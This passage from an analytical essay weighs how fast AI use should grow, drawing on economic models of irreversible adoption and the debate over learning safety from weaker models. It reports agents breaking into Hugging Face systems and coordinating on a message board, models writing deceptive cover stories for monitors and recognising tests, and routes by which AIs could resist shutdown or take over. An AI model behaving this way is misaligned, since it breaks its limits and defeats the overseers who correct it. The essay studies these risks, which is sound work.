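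One can also read the episode as a near miss that did little harm mainly because of luck. The model published a training method, which was useful to the people who read it. An equally persistent model with access to confidential files might have published those, and OpenAI would again have taken them down after others had copied them. Limiting access to the model kept the number of users small but did not control what the model could send out.

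The near-miss reading fits the Hugging Face attack even better. The agents gained administrator control over part of OpenAI's research systems, and they were only trying to pass a test. Ajeya Cotra, one of the outside investigators, wrote on the blog Planned Obsolescence that, in her personal view, the attack was a major warning shot that "might be the last one we get". OpenAI also calls it a warning shot, so both agree that it was serious. They seem to differ more on whether developers can expect further warnings that do as little harm as this one.

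That depends partly on whether later models will be as easy to catch as the July agents, which crashed a shared service and left tens of thousands of messages behind. More capable agents might do neither. Researchers cited in Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) think that better security controls alone will not prevent similar incidents as agents improve. But the quick alert in September is evidence that OpenAI learned something from July.

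A developer also has to apply what it learns in one setting to others. OpenAI built new safeguards after its long-running model misbehaved, but it acknowledged that it deliberately left them off in the hacking evaluation. It had an even earlier chance to act in late May, more than six weeks before the break-in, when its staff first saw agents reaching the internet without permission.

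## How fast should use grow while the risks are still being learned?

A developer that learns from every stage still has to decide how large to make the next one and when to start it. Economists have studied this choice since the 1970s, first for land and later for AI. They recommend very different speeds, mainly because their models are based on different assumptions about where knowledge comes from and whether people can undo a decision.

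### The value of keeping a choice open

Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, considered whether to develop a wilderness when people might later learn that it was worth more untouched. Henry (1974), in *Investment decisions under uncertainty*, considered a ring road around Paris that would destroy public forests. Felling a forest can't be undone, so a planner who waits a year, and can still build the road then, gains something by keeping the choice open. Economists call this gain quasi-option value, which the OECD defines as the value of the information that people gain by delaying an irreversible commitment.

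Suppose a new technology is safe with probability 0.9. In each of two periods, full use brings a benefit of 10 if the technology is safe and a loss of 60 if it is dangerous. Using it at one-tenth of full scale brings one-tenth of the benefit or loss. One period of use reveals whether it is safe, and both periods count equally. Before anyone knows whether it is safe, a period of full use has an expected value of 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 60 = 3.

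| Policy | First period | Second period | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full adoption, irreversible | 3 | 3, because nobody can stop | 6 |
| Full adoption, reversible | 3 | 0.9 × 10 = 9, because people stop if it is dangerous | 12 |
| One-tenth pilot, reversible | 0.1 × 3 = 0.3 | 9 | 9.3 |
| One-tenth pilot, irreversible | 0.3 | 9 − 0.1 × 6 = 8.4, because the pilot continues even if it is dangerous | 8.7 |
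| Waiting, if time alone reveals the truth | 0 | 9 | 9 |
| Waiting, if it does not | 0 | 3 | 3 |
| Pilot too small to reveal anything | 0.3 | 3 | 3.3 |

Suppose a planner can either adopt the technology fully and permanently now, or wait one period and learn its consequences. The planner values adoption at 6. If the planner overlooks the information to come, waiting seems to be worth only 3, so the planner adopts. Accounting for that information raises the value of waiting to 9, so the planner waits. The quasi-option value is the amount that the information adds to the value of waiting, 9 − 3 = 6.

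Fisher and Hanemann (1985), in *Quasi-Option Value*, stress that a positive option value doesn't always make waiting the better choice. If *p* is the chance of danger, irreversible adoption is worth 20 − 140*p* and waiting is worth 10 − 10*p*. Waiting is better only if *p* is above 1/13, or about 7.7%. Below that, the planner should adopt at once, even though adoption can't be reversed.

*The Irreversibility Effect Revisited* reports that the argument for caution holds in more kinds of problem than economists had recognised, but fails when people are very unwilling to let their consumption vary over time.

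### Learning by waiting

In the table, waiting is worth 9 if people can learn the risks while nobody is using the technology, and 3 if they can't. Fisher and Hanemann give examples of both cases. Biologists can learn by waiting, since they can study whether a forest plant has medicinal uses without anyone clearing the forest. An oil company has to learn by doing, because it must drill to find out whether there is oil under the seabed.

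Acemoglu and Lensman (2023), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, assume that society learns only by waiting. In their model, each sector of the economy can switch from an old technology to a new one that improves faster. The new one may turn out to be harmful, and a sector that is using it at that point may be unable to switch back. Every year without a disaster makes a future disaster less likely. A sector should switch when

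gain this year > *μ* × *λ* × *η* × *K*

where *μ* is the current probability that the technology is dangerous, *λ* is the yearly rate at which a real danger would show itself, *η* is the chance of being unable to switch back, and *K* is the total cost, now and later, of being stuck. Sectors where the technology could do the least damage should switch first. The others follow as *μ* falls, slowly at the start and then faster.

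In the paper's example, *μ*, the probability that the new technology is dangerous, starts at 20%. If the danger is real, it takes 20 years on average to appear. After 20 years with no sign of it, *μ* falls to about 8%, and after 40 years to about 3%. The old technology improves by 2% a year. If the new one improves by 2.6% a year, the best path reaches full adoption in about 40 years. If it improves by 3.8% a year, the best path takes almost 60.

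A better technology may need to spread more slowly, odd as that seems. Suppose the technology in the two-period example becomes twice as powerful in the second period, so that both the benefit and the loss double. Irreversible adoption is now worth 3 + 6 = 9, while waiting for time to reveal whether the technology is dangerous is worth 18. The advantage of waiting has grown from 3 to 9. Most of the benefit comes later, so the planner gives up little by missing the first period, whereas adopting early would leave the planner stuck with a much larger loss if the technology proved dangerous.

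The 60-year figure depends heavily on the assumption that a stuck sector stays stuck forever. Acemoglu and Lensman discount the future at 4% a year, so a permanent yearly loss that grows by 2.6% a year is worth 1 ÷ (0.04 − 0.026), or about 71 times the first year's loss, and one that grows by 3.8% is worth 500 times. The difference would be far smaller if people could find a remedy within 20 years. Faster growth also brings forward the first switch, though it delays the last. By their formula, the first sectors should switch after about nine years in the fast case and 18 in the slow one.

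Real adoption has been much faster than this. Hundreds of millions of people were using AI every week within three years of the paper. Acemoglu and Lensman would expect companies to move too fast, because a company bears only part of the damage from a disaster. They show that a government could correct this by taxing each sector for the expected harm its companies ignore. The tax would require detailed knowledge of each sector, so they also suggest a simpler rule that bars the most dangerous uses until a set date.

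### Learning by doing

Gans (2024), in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, assumes the opposite, that a danger can be discovered only through use. In his model, the chance of discovering a real danger in the first period equals the level of use as a fraction of full use. A pilot at one-tenth of full use would therefore have a 90% chance of missing a real danger in that period.

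If people can reverse their decision, the two-period example then gives

3*x* + 9 − 6(1 − *x*) = 3 + 9*x*

The first term is the expected value of use in the first period. The 9 comes from full use of a safe technology in the second, and the last term is the expected loss from expanding use of a dangerous technology because nobody noticed the danger. The total is highest, at 12, when *x* = 1, so the best policy is to let everyone use the technology from the start. If full adoption can be reversed, it is worthwhile as long as the chance of danger is below 25%, although a single period of use has a positive expected value only below about 14%. Between these figures, the planner accepts an expected loss in the first period to learn whether to continue use in the second.

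If people can't reverse the decision to adopt, there is a further loss, because early adopters must keep using the technology even if it proves dangerous. The total becomes 3 + 9*x* − 6*x*², which is highest when *x* is three quarters. With no prospect of learning, the planner would have adopted fully, so the planner should start more slowly when learning is possible. For a planner who thinks the chance of danger is 15%, the prospect of learning instead raises the best starting level from zero to about 47% of full use.

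Gans's case for speed depends on how much use it takes to learn. If any pilot of size *x* reveals the whole truth, as the one-tenth pilot does in the table, the total is 9 + 3*x* when people can reverse it and 9 − 3*x* when they can't. A larger pilot is therefore still better when it is reversible, but otherwise the best pilot is the smallest one that is still informative. A pilot too small to reveal anything is worth only 3.3, less than the 6 from adopting everywhere without knowing. *Pilot Early, Commit Late* (2026), which models companies adopting AI, also treats a pilot as valuable only because it changes what the company can do when it later decides whether to commit.

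Some harms take a larger pilot to reveal than others, and some, like the traffic jam caused by the navigation app, appear only at full scale. Gans makes a similar point about laboratory studies, which can reveal a product's direct effects but not how a whole society will change its behaviour in response. His argument for speed is therefore strongest for harms that appear only with wide use and that people can undo afterwards.

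### A speed limit that changes with the evidence

People learn about AI both by using it and by waiting. In *Technology Speed Limits*, Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026) model both together and ask what rule a regulator should set for a company that may know more than the regulator.

Let *ℓ*ₜ be the level of the technology in period *t*, meaning how far the company has developed or deployed it. The level can never fall. The technology is either good (*θ* = 1) or bad (*θ* = 0). Society's payoff, *v*(*θ*, *ℓ*), is zero when the level is zero. It rises with the level if the technology is good and falls with the level if it is bad. The company's payoff is *g*(*v*), where *g* is an increasing convex function and *g*(0) = 0, so the company gains when society gains and loses when society loses, but gives relatively more weight to the gains. Information increases with the level and with time. The company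 always knows at least as much as the regulator, and the regulator doesn't know how the company learns.

The regulator begins by working out the path it would choose if it controlled the technology itself and had only its own information. This path, *c*₁ ≤ *c*₂ ≤ … ≤ *c*_T, gives the highest value of

E[Σ *β*^(*t*−1) × *v*(*θ*, *c*ₜ)]

where E means the expected value and *β* is the weight on each later period relative to the one before. The regulator then uses the path as a cap. The company pays a penalty *φ*ₜ, which is zero if *ℓ*ₜ ≤ *c*ₜ and infinite if the company goes any higher. The cap is adaptive because each *c*ₜ depends on what the regulator has learned by then.

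Their first theorem states that no other rule gives society a better worst case. For each possible rule *φ*, take the company's way of learning, *F*, and its payoff function, *g*, that would leave society worst off. The adaptive cap achieves

max over *φ* of min over *F* and *g* of E[Σ *β*^(*t*−1) × *v*(*θ*, *ℓ*ₜ)]

where *ℓ*ₜ is the level that the company chooses under the rule.

The second theorem is that, if the number of possible levels is finite, the adaptive cap is the only rule with this guarantee that is also time-consistent. A rule is time-consistent if the regulator could never later switch to another rule that would be at least as good in every case and better in some. A permanent cap fails this test in the two-period example because the regulator would want to lift it after a successful pilot.

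Suppose, in that example, that only use reveals whether the technology is safe, that nobody can reverse adoption, and that one-tenth is the smallest informative pilot. The regulator then caps use at one-tenth in the first period, and in the second removes the cap if the technology is safe and keeps it if not. A company that knows no more than the regulator will go up to the cap, and the expected value to society is 8.7. If the company knew from the start whether the technology was dangerous, it would not begin in the dangerous case, and the expected value would rise to 0.9 × (1 + 10) = 9.9. The company's private knowledge can only help, because any news bad enough to slow a company that gives the losses too little weight would also make society want to slow down.

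### What else time can buy

People can use the time gained by waiting to make the technology safer, as well as to learn whether it is dangerous. If waiting one period halved the chance of danger from 10% to 5%, waiting would be worth 0.95 × 10 − 0.05 × 60 = 6.5 even if nobody learned whether the technology was dangerous. That is slightly more than the value of adopting irreversibly at once. Koh and Sanguanmoo show that both of their theorems still hold if a bad technology can become good over time.

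*Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) examines how much a delay would improve safety. The AI Futures Project has proposed limiting the risk of catastrophe from each leading AI company, for example to 1% a month. But governments also don't want to fall too far behind a rival country. Gan asks whether a regulator can promise both to keep risk under a monthly ceiling and to delay no advance in AI by more than 12 months.

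In Gan's scenario, the last model would be about 57 times as dangerous as the ceiling allows if nobody had done any safety research. Researchers therefore have to halve the danger almost six times. Using all the lab's computing power, they would need about 17 months at Gan's reference rate of progress. The lab has 30 months, which is 18 months of development at full speed plus the permitted 12-month delay. If safety research progresses at less than 57% of the reference rate, the lab cannot keep both promises on any schedule.

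Under one schedule that comes close to this limit, the lab spends the first year entirely on safety research and then follows its original development plan a year late. By then the lab has four times as much computing power, so development needs only an eighth of the total instead of half, and most of the rest can go to safety. The lab can keep both promises if safety research is at least 69% as productive as in the reference case. At that level, the chance of catastrophe is 8%, compared with 75% at full speed in the reference case. But customers lose all the value of the lab's services for two years, and 13% of that value over five years.

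The 75% figure comes from the AI Futures Project, and Gan notes that surveys of AI researchers give medians of 5% to 10%. If the starting risk is lower and the regulator lowers the ceiling in proportion, safety research still has to be just as productive. So whether both promises can be kept depends mostly on how productive safety research is, which nobody has measured.

Moving slowly can be worthwhile even when everyone knows a technology is safe. *Too fast to adjust* (Levy Yeyati, 2026) compares two paths that automate the same 35% of work. Adoption goes from 10% to 90% of its final level in 14.6 years on one path and in 4.4 years on the other. Retraining places are limited, so the faster path creates longer queues, and more people give up on finding new work. On that path, 26% of displaced workers permanently leave the labour force, compared with 8% on the slower one.

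For the faster path to be better overall, AI would have to raise labour productivity by at least a further 7.2% by the time adoption is complete. Levy Yeyati takes a low estimate of 4.1% and a high estimate of 9.4% from OECD work, so the faster path is better only on the high estimate. If AI eventually automates 25% of work instead of 35%, the required gain falls to 3.8% and the faster path is better on both estimates. The number of retraining places is also an assumption. Even so, a small pilot would miss this harm, because there would be a retraining place for everyone it displaced.

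### The cost of delay

In the two-period example, waiting yields 3 less than reversible full adoption, because people miss a period of use. The loss could be much larger for an AI that could cure most diseases. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, considers the timing of AI far more capable than people, and counts only the interests of people already alive. About 170,000 people die every day, some 62 million a year, and he thinks such an AI might prevent most deaths from disease and ageing.

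Bostrom starts with a choice between launching superintelligence now and never launching it. He assumes that people have an average of 40 years left without it and 1,400 with it, which is what they could expect if they kept the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old. If *x* is the chance that the launch kills everyone, launching raises life expectancy when (1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40, or when *x* is below about 97%. This limit is so high almost entirely because of the 1,400-year assumption. If superintelligence added only 20 years to the average life, the limit would be 33%.

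When Bostrom allows for a delay, its best length depends on how quickly safety improves. A short wait is enough if safety improves very quickly, and waiting gains little if it hardly improves. The best wait is longest when safety improves at a rate between these extremes, but even then it is usually less than ten years unless the initial risk is very high. Bostrom also expects safety research to go fastest once researchers can study the finished system. He therefore often favours being "swift to harbor, slow to berth", which means developing the system quickly and then pausing for months or a few years before full deployment.

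Gan's main scenario favours pausing at the beginning instead, largely because it assumes that safety research is equally productive throughout and that early findings still protect later models. If research productivity tripled as models improved and half of the early knowledge became useless, the best time to begin a 12-month pause would move from the start to the ninth month of an 18-month development period. Waiting much longer adds a danger, because people are already living with a powerful model during a late pause.

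Haggstrom's *Full speed ahead* objects that Bostrom's paper argues for speeding up AI, a position Haggstrom finds abhorrent in present circumstances. In a discussion of *Optimal timing for superintelligence*, Bostrom told a critic that he was not arguing that counting only existing people is the correct approach, or the one he would endorse overall. He notes that counting future generations too could make even a very long delay worthwhile, if the delay made extinction less likely.

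A fixed launch date is rarely the best plan when people can test the system. In another of Bostrom's models, the developer runs a new safety test each time researchers have reduced the risk by a fifth. The developer launches early if the system keeps passing and late if it keeps failing. Bostrom warns that this works only if the people in charge let the results change their decision.

### Inputs that nobody can measure

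All these models need a probability that the technology is dangerous. Koh and Sanguanmoo (2024) note in *Robust Technology Regulation* that when experts and forecasters estimated the extreme risks from AI, a fairly high estimate was about 100 times a fairly low one. In the two-period example, an adviser who puts the chance of danger at 0.1% should recommend irreversible adoption at once, which is worth 19.9 on that estimate, while an adviser who puts it at 10% should recommend waiting or a pilot.

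The adaptive cap protects society from the regulator's ignorance about the company, but not from the regulator's own mistaken estimate of the danger. In the example, a regulator who thought the chance of danger was 1% would set no effective cap. If the true chance were 10%, society would get 6 instead of 8.7. New evidence should change the cap. In June 2026 Koh and Sanguanmoo wrote that more powerful AI systems had not caused significant harm, and the next month OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. Nobody can say exactly how much the break-in should raise the estimated chance of a much larger disaster, or how much the cap should change as a result.

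The size of the worst loss is just as uncertain. If full use of a dangerous technology loses *D* per period instead of 60, the irreversible one-tenth pilot is worth 9.9 − 0.02*D*, which is better than never using the technology as long as *D* is below 495. But suppose there is a one-in-ten chance of losing 60, a one-in-100 chance of losing 600, a one-in-1,000 chance of losing 6,000, and so on without end. Each possibility adds 6 to the expected loss, so the expected loss has no limit, and making the pilot smaller doesn't help. The recommendation then depends on which losses the analyst leaves off the list.

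The models avoid this by putting an upper limit on the damage. In Acemoglu and Lensman's illustration, the damage is at most five times a sector's output. In Bostrom's first model, the most anyone can lose is the 40 years they would otherwise have lived, which is partly why such a high risk comes out as acceptable. The models are most useful for harms that are serious but limited, such as lost jobs or a wave of fraud.

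### When the company learns more than the regulator

A company often knows more than the regulator about its own technology, and it may bear only part of the harm. If it bore half of the loss in the two-period example, it would want to continue as long as the chance of danger was below 25%, while society would want to stop at about 14%. Koh and Sanguanmoo's 2024 paper shows that as a company expands and nothing bad happens, it can remain just optimistic enough to continue at every step, even though a regulator with the same information would stop.

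A tax on each further step may not prevent this, because the company may always be optimistic enough to pay it. They show that the result for society can then be arbitrarily bad. A fixed upper limit prevents this because the company cannot go past it, however optimistic it is. They recommend no extra charge for each step below the limit, so that the company stays free to stop when it learns something bad.

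Both of their papers rely on a company that stops when it learns something bad enough, but some companies wouldn't stop. Acemoglu and Lensman give the example of AI disinformation, which could be disastrous for democracy but profitable for social media platforms. A company like that would expand to any cap regardless of what it knew, so the regulator has to learn for itself whether the technology is dangerous. If the regulator sees the result of the irreversible one-tenth pilot, the pilot is worth 8.7 to society. If the company keeps the result to itself and the regulator lifts the cap on schedule, the company expands whether or not the technology is dangerous. The pilot is then worth only 3.3, less than the 6 society would get from allowing full use from the start.

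## Can trial and error work for AI whose failure could be irreversible?

Economic models of adoption assume that someone can still act on what a pilot reveals, even if only by refusing to expand it. That assumption may not hold for an AI capable enough to stop people from correcting it. Even Wildavsky accepted that people have to anticipate dangers they could not recover from. Yet OpenAI and Google DeepMind plan to learn how to control very powerful AI largely from earlier systems, and their argument for this depends on AI improving gradually.

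### The argument from continuity

In 2025 OpenAI argued that because AI progress is continuous, "deployment aids rather than opposes safety". It thinks people in the field disagreed about the release of ChatGPT because they had different expectations of how AI would progress. Those who expected a sudden jump to very powerful AI saw the release as bad for safety, while those who expected steady progress saw it as a chance to learn.

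If each model is only a little more capable than the last, the worst it can do should be only a little worse than something people have already survived. For example, an agent that can steal one password should arrive before one that can take over a data centre. A developer that catches the first then has time to build defences against the second.

Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* states the assumption more exactly as "approximate continuity", meaning that general capabilities will not make large jumps if inputs such as computing power and research effort grow fairly gradually. The company thinks that if AI went in one step from the chatbots of 2025 to a system that made all human work obsolete, developers would very likely have missed some major problem. With gradual progress, they can test their methods on each new model and find out which of their beliefs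 were wrong, and they need to prepare only for abilities that could plausibly arise over the next several increases in scale.

This assumption does not limit how fast AI progresses in calendar time. Google DeepMind thinks AI could plausibly automate AI research and so speed up its own development. Suppose a developer takes 12 weeks to discover and fix a new kind of misbehaviour. If a new generation of models arrives every 48 weeks, the fix is ready 36 weeks before the next generation. If one arrives every two weeks, six more generations will exist by the time the fix is ready, even though each is only a small step beyond the last. Google DeepMind proposes having AI do more of the safety work too, which helps only if people can trust or check that work.

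The company also relies on trial and error more for some kinds of harm than for others. It recommends staged deployment against what it calls mistakes, where an AI causes harm without knowing it, as when an agent running a power grid overloads a line that needs maintenance. It treats misalignment, where an AI knowingly does something its developer didn't intend, more like the problem of a dishonest employee, and adds access limits and monitoring meant to prevent severe harm even if the model can't be trusted. Since the company also wants to prevent the most severe harms before anyone has seen them happen, its continuity argument supports learning only from small failures.

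### What has to be true for lessons to carry over

Behaviour can change suddenly even when ability improves gradually. A thief practising on a lock may get slightly better every day, but he robs the house only once he can open the door, so someone watching for burglaries would see none until then. Similarly, an AI that wanted more power could behave well through ten increasingly capable generations because it expected to be caught, then try to gain power once it no longer expected that.

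Experience with weak models can protect people from strong ones only if the dangerous tendency shows up in some form while a model is still too weak to do irreparable harm. People then have to recognise the tendency and find a remedy that removes it rather than just its visible signs. The remedy has to keep working as models become more capable. The developer also needs enough time to apply it before the next model arrives, and has to be willing to use that time.

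OpenAI's experience with its long-running model met most of these conditions. But the model wasn't trying to hide anything from its users, and it couldn't stop OpenAI from pausing it.

### The first critical try

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argued in 2022 that people have to align a sufficiently powerful AI correctly on the first "critical" try, meaning the first attempt whose failure would remove the chance to try again. Discovering such a failure quickly would not help, because no one could correct it.

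In 2026 Yudkowsky compared the problem to space missions, where engineers usually can't reach a probe to repair it. The designers of the Viking 1 lander prepared for this by making it able to receive new software from Earth. In November 1982, after the lander had spent six years on Mars, NASA sent an update to protect its ageing battery. The update accidentally overwrote the software that pointed the antenna, so the lander could no longer receive a correction.

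An AI could deliberately damage the means of correcting it. *Expert warns AI could create confusion to undermine governments* (Gibbs, 2026) reports a lecture by the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano on how this might happen. An AI resisting a shutdown could recruit human allies or set people with conflicting aims against each other. The public might not know whether the AI was dangerous or the government was abusing its powers. A government technically able to switch off the AI might then hesitate to do so, or meet resistance from its citizens.

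Yudkowsky's next example is the Mars Observer, an $813 million probe that NASA lost contact with in August 1993, three days before it was due to enter orbit around Mars. Investigators thought that fuel and oxidiser had probably leaked past valves during the 11-month journey and reacted when the engine was prepared for use. NASA knew the relevant physics and had flown other probes, but no test on Earth had put that equipment through 11 months of weightlessness.

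He also uses the example of the Maginot Line, the fortifications that France began building in 1929 after its heavy losses in the First World War. In May 1940 German tanks came through the Ardennes forest, which French commanders had expected to delay an army for much longer, and France surrendered within six weeks. The lessons France had learned from fighting Germany before were about an earlier kind of war, and after the defeat it could not rebuild the line and try again.

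Military historians could object that the Maginot Line did much of its job, which was to push any attack further north, and that the mobile defence behind it failed. The example is also weak because Germany had only one try too, and succeeded. Having only one try makes failure permanent, but it doesn't show that failure is likely. Yudkowsky needs another reason to think that people will fail with AI.

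His reason is that safe tests differ from the dangerous situation because they are safe. Lending someone $10 reveals little about whether they would return $1 billion, since they may repay the small loan to get the large one. Similarly, a developer can safely observe an AI only while it could not take over, and an AI that knew it could not take over would have no reason to try.

### Problems that training hides

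A developer trying to remove a fault could also teach the model to conceal it. John Wentworth, another alignment researcher, made this point in *Worlds Where Iterative Design Fails* (2022). He argued that engineers can usually fix the problems they can see, so the cases most likely to end in disaster are those where the problem is hidden. If he is right, a long record of fixing visible faults is less reassuring than it seems.

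Suppose a developer rewards a model for reports that reviewers judge accurate. Reviewers catch 80% of false claims, and the developer trains the model to avoid the kinds they catch. Complaints may fall by 80% while the false claims they miss stay just as common. If the model also learns which claims reviewers find hard to check, it could make more false claims than before and still receive fewer complaints. The developer would see steady improvement in either case.

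OpenAI's thumbs-up reward for GPT-4o had a milder version of this effect, but users noticed the flattery within days. More worryingly, Mills's sources in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (2026) say that the most advanced internal models sometimes hide their reasoning entirely or write a deceptive "cover story" that satisfies the monitors. OpenAI caught many earlier problems by reading what its models wrote, so such concealment would weaken one of its main ways of learning from error.

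As a precaution, Google DeepMind suggests monitoring a model during training without rewarding or punishing it based on the monitor's results, because punishing behaviour the monitor detects may teach the model to hide it. This keeps the monitor useful, but the developer must find another way to correct the behaviour.

### What people can learn beforehand

Christiano, who previously led alignment research at OpenAI, replied to Yudkowsky in *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022). He agreed that people have to get alignment right on the first critical try. But he thought Yudkowsky often treated this as meaning that nobody could learn anything from earlier experiments and failures. Yudkowsky says he never claimed that. He thinks people will learn from weaker systems, as NASA did from earlier probes, but probably not enough.

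Christiano expected researchers to learn a lot from weaker models. They can build small models that show particular failures, including models that pretend to be aligned, and study them while they are harmless. Developers also train models continuously as they become more capable, so no method has to keep working across one enormous leap from weak AI to strong. Because training rewards impressive results, he thought it would be hard for a model to conceal great ability for long. He expected people to see an AI do something slightly less impressive before any AI could design a technology that would let it overpower humanity.

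He also expected AI to help with alignment research before it became catastrophically dangerous, since checking a proposed solution is usually easier than inventing one. This argument is stronger for research that can be tested now. For instance, people can run a new monitor on examples of a known kind of cheating to see whether it catches them. It is much harder to check whether a training method would keep a far more capable model honest, because that model doesn't exist yet.

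Christiano was much less hopeful about institutions. Companies usually fix a technical problem because their product fails until they do. He thought a company could probably build valuable AI products without solving alignment, so it might not face a failure that forced it to act until it was too late. Fruit growers had to protect bees to have a crop, but an AI company with happy customers may have no similar reason to fix a danger that hasn't yet hurt them.

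In *On “first critical tries” in AI alignment*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith points out that drinking from a new bottle of water is a critical try, because anyone it fatally poisoned couldn't learn from the mistake. People drink anyway because poison is so unlikely. A critical try is frightening only when there is a substantial chance of failure and no good way to reduce it first.

People sometimes get difficult things right the first time, as Carlsmith illustrates with the Moon landing. Engineers worked on similar problems where mistakes would do less harm until they were confident enough to attempt the landing. Two months beforehand, Apollo 10's crew flew the same type of lander to within about 15 kilometres of the surface. That rehearsal was informative because gravity acts the same way in a rehearsal as in a real landing. A rehearsal for AI is less informative if the model can detect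 that it is being tested, because it may then behave differently than it would in real use.

Carlsmith (2025), in *Giving AIs safe motivations*, distinguishes safe inputs from dangerous ones, which are situations where an AI could go rogue and succeed. The first step of his plan is to make an AI follow instructions reliably on safe inputs, which developers can do partly by trial and error. They then need reason to believe that the good behaviour will continue on dangerous inputs, where trial and error would be too risky.

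### Four ways AIs could gain decisive power

Whether there will be a critical try depends on how much power AIs gain. Carlsmith ties it to the first moment when AIs have a "decisive strategic advantage", meaning roughly that they could kill or disempower all humans if they tried. He distinguishes four ways they could have this advantage.

| Kind of advantage | What it would take for AIs to prevail | Could people avoid giving AIs this advantage? |
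|---|---|---|
| Unilateral | One AI tries, with no help from other AIs | Plausibly, by keeping the rest of the world strong compared with any single AI |
| Coordinated | Several AIs that are able to plan together all try | Harder, because people may rely on some AIs to restrain others |
| Short-term correlated | Many AIs seek power separately within a short time | Harder still, because the AIs don't need to communicate |
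| Long-term correlated | Many AIs seek power separately over a long time | Easier than the short-term kind, because people have time to deal with each attempt |

Carlsmith thinks people should try to ensure that no single AI can ever take over the world. If several companies have models of similar strength and defenders keep improving their security, an AI that went rogue alone would face well-equipped opponents. This goal becomes difficult to achieve if one AI can improve or copy itself much faster than anyone else can respond.

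The obvious way to restrain a superhuman hacker is with superhuman defenders, which may also be AIs. All of these AIs together might then be able to take over, even though none could alone. Carlsmith suggests relying more on tools that have no goals of their own and on technologies whose properties people can verify. Developers could also deny AIs the private channels they would need to plan together, though he expects this to work better for slightly superhuman systems than for far more capable ones.

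The message board that OpenAI's agents used during the attack on Hugging Face shows how hard it can be to close the channels agents use to communicate. These agents could not have taken over anything much larger. They were copies of only two models, and copies of the same model are likely to make similar choices. A company that uses one copy to monitor another should therefore expect less protection than from two independent monitors.

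AIs could also act at about the same time without any plan. A war or natural disaster could simultaneously improve many AIs' chances of success, and one AI's visible attempt could encourage others to join it. People may be able to regain full control between escapes that are six months apart, but they are much less likely to if the escapes are two days apart.

For long-term correlated attempts, ordinary trial and error still works if people respond quickly. For the other kinds, the best use of trial and error may be to test the defences that keep any failure survivable. This is close to what Morone and Woodhouse recommended for dangerous technologies. But developers may not know when an AI first gains a decisive advantage, and even if they get that case right, a more powerful AI could follow.

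### How much carries over?

The two sides agree on more than their tone suggests. Both accept that developers may face a critical try, an attempt whose failure could be irreversible, and that they can learn something useful about stronger models by studying weaker ones. They disagree about how much developers can learn this way.

*reevaluating agi ruin in 2026*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that small steps make the problem manageable. A method that aligned GPT-3 doesn't have to work on GPT-5.4, since developers only have to get from GPT-5.2 to GPT-5.4, then from GPT-5.4 to GPT-5.5, and so on. One reader replied that this leaves people hoping to update their defences before an opponent does anything drastic.

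Suppose ten steps separate today's models from the first one that could take over, and each step has a 5% chance of breaking the safeguards that worked before. If nobody repairs any breaks, the chance that the safeguards are intact after all ten steps is 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%. If developers notice and repair nine out of ten breaks in the first nine steps, the chance rises to 91%. If models become better at hiding and developers notice and repair only half of those breaks, the chance is 76%.

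In each of these cases, the last step is no more likely than the others to break the safeguards. Yudkowsky would reject that assumption because the last step is the first at which the AI could succeed if it tried. If that step has a 30% chance of breaking the safeguards, the developers who catch nine out of ten earlier breaks still have only a 67% chance of success. Nobody knows the real numbers, but the example shows that the two sides have to argue about how many faults people will catch on the way and how different the last step will be.

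The record so far somewhat supports the small-step view. *reevaluating agi ruin in 2026* points out that developers already use AI heavily in AI research, yet have not seen the sudden gain in ability that Yudkowsky expected to bring out many of the problems. OpenAI found that models that did better on tests built from earlier failures behaved more safely in real use. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, Evan Hubinger (evhub, 2025), an alignment researcher at Anthropic, reported that most current language models seemed pretty well aligned, but he remained very worried about future models.

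There is also evidence against relying on trial and error. OpenAI's tests, designed for models that worked briefly, missed the persistence of one that worked for a long time, so a fairly small change in how people used a model made earlier tests inadequate. According to Gibbs, Christiano said in his lectures that AI systems can recognise tests and already adjust their behaviour to what an evaluator seems to want. The first models to do this were weak enough for people to notice, as Christiano had hoped in 2022, but that hasn't yet led to a reliable solution.

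Trial and error also depends on the pace of progress, because even a lesson that applies fully to the next model is no help if that model is finished before anyone learns the lesson. Mills reports that Anthropic's alignment lead wrote in September 2026 that development was quickly becoming too fast for the company to keep safe.

Developers could measure how well fixes carry over from one model to the next. When a company fixes a fault in one model, it could record the remedy, apply it unchanged to the next three models, and publish how often the fault returns. The case for proceeding in small steps would look much stronger if remedies usually lasted for three generations, and much weaker if half of them failed on the next model. Because these results would come entirely from models that couldn't take over, they couldn't settle what would happen with the first model that could, but they would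 replace some guesses about the earlier models with evidence.

### Christiano's warning in November 2026

Christiano, who has been one of the best-known defenders of learning from experiments, joined the board of the OpenAI Foundation in September 2026. In a statement at the time, quoted in *AI accident is most likely reason you will die* (Gibbs, 2026), he warned of a "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control in the very near term". He added that the industry, including OpenAI, was not on track to reduce the risk to an acceptable level.

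In November he gave the Hinton Lectures, an annual series in Toronto. Wells (2026), in *Driverless*, reports that he saw a high risk of an AI takeover within three years. He put the odds at "something like a coin flip" if development continued as fast as possible. By a takeover he meant that AI systems pursuing their own goals would be in charge, and that a person trying to stop them would have as little effect as one trying to stop the American military.

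In *Paul Christiano* (Patel, 2026), an interview published the same month, Christiano put the risk of a takeover within a year nearer to 10% than to 1%. He put the chance of superintelligence within a year at about one in three if developers didn't slow down. These are one researcher's judgments, and they can't be tested directly against past events. The results of the 2022 forecasting tournament suggested that good judgment on short-run questions wouldn't prove him right about this one.

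His position has changed less than these numbers suggest. In 2022 he already thought that catastrophically risky AI could plausibly arrive soon, that there might be no clear warning, and that a takeover could be abrupt. He was hopeful mainly about the science. Four years later he still expects better training and grading to help for the next few generations of models. But according to Patel, he thinks no single current approach has more than a 50% chance of letting people control a superintelligence. The plan is largely to hope that AIs find the solution while they are rapidly improving.

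Christiano appears to believe that lessons carry over for several steps, but perhaps not for all of them. He also doubts that companies would notice problems during rapid progress, or respond properly if they did. In terms of the ten-step example, he worries that developers would catch too small a share of faults and have too little time between steps.

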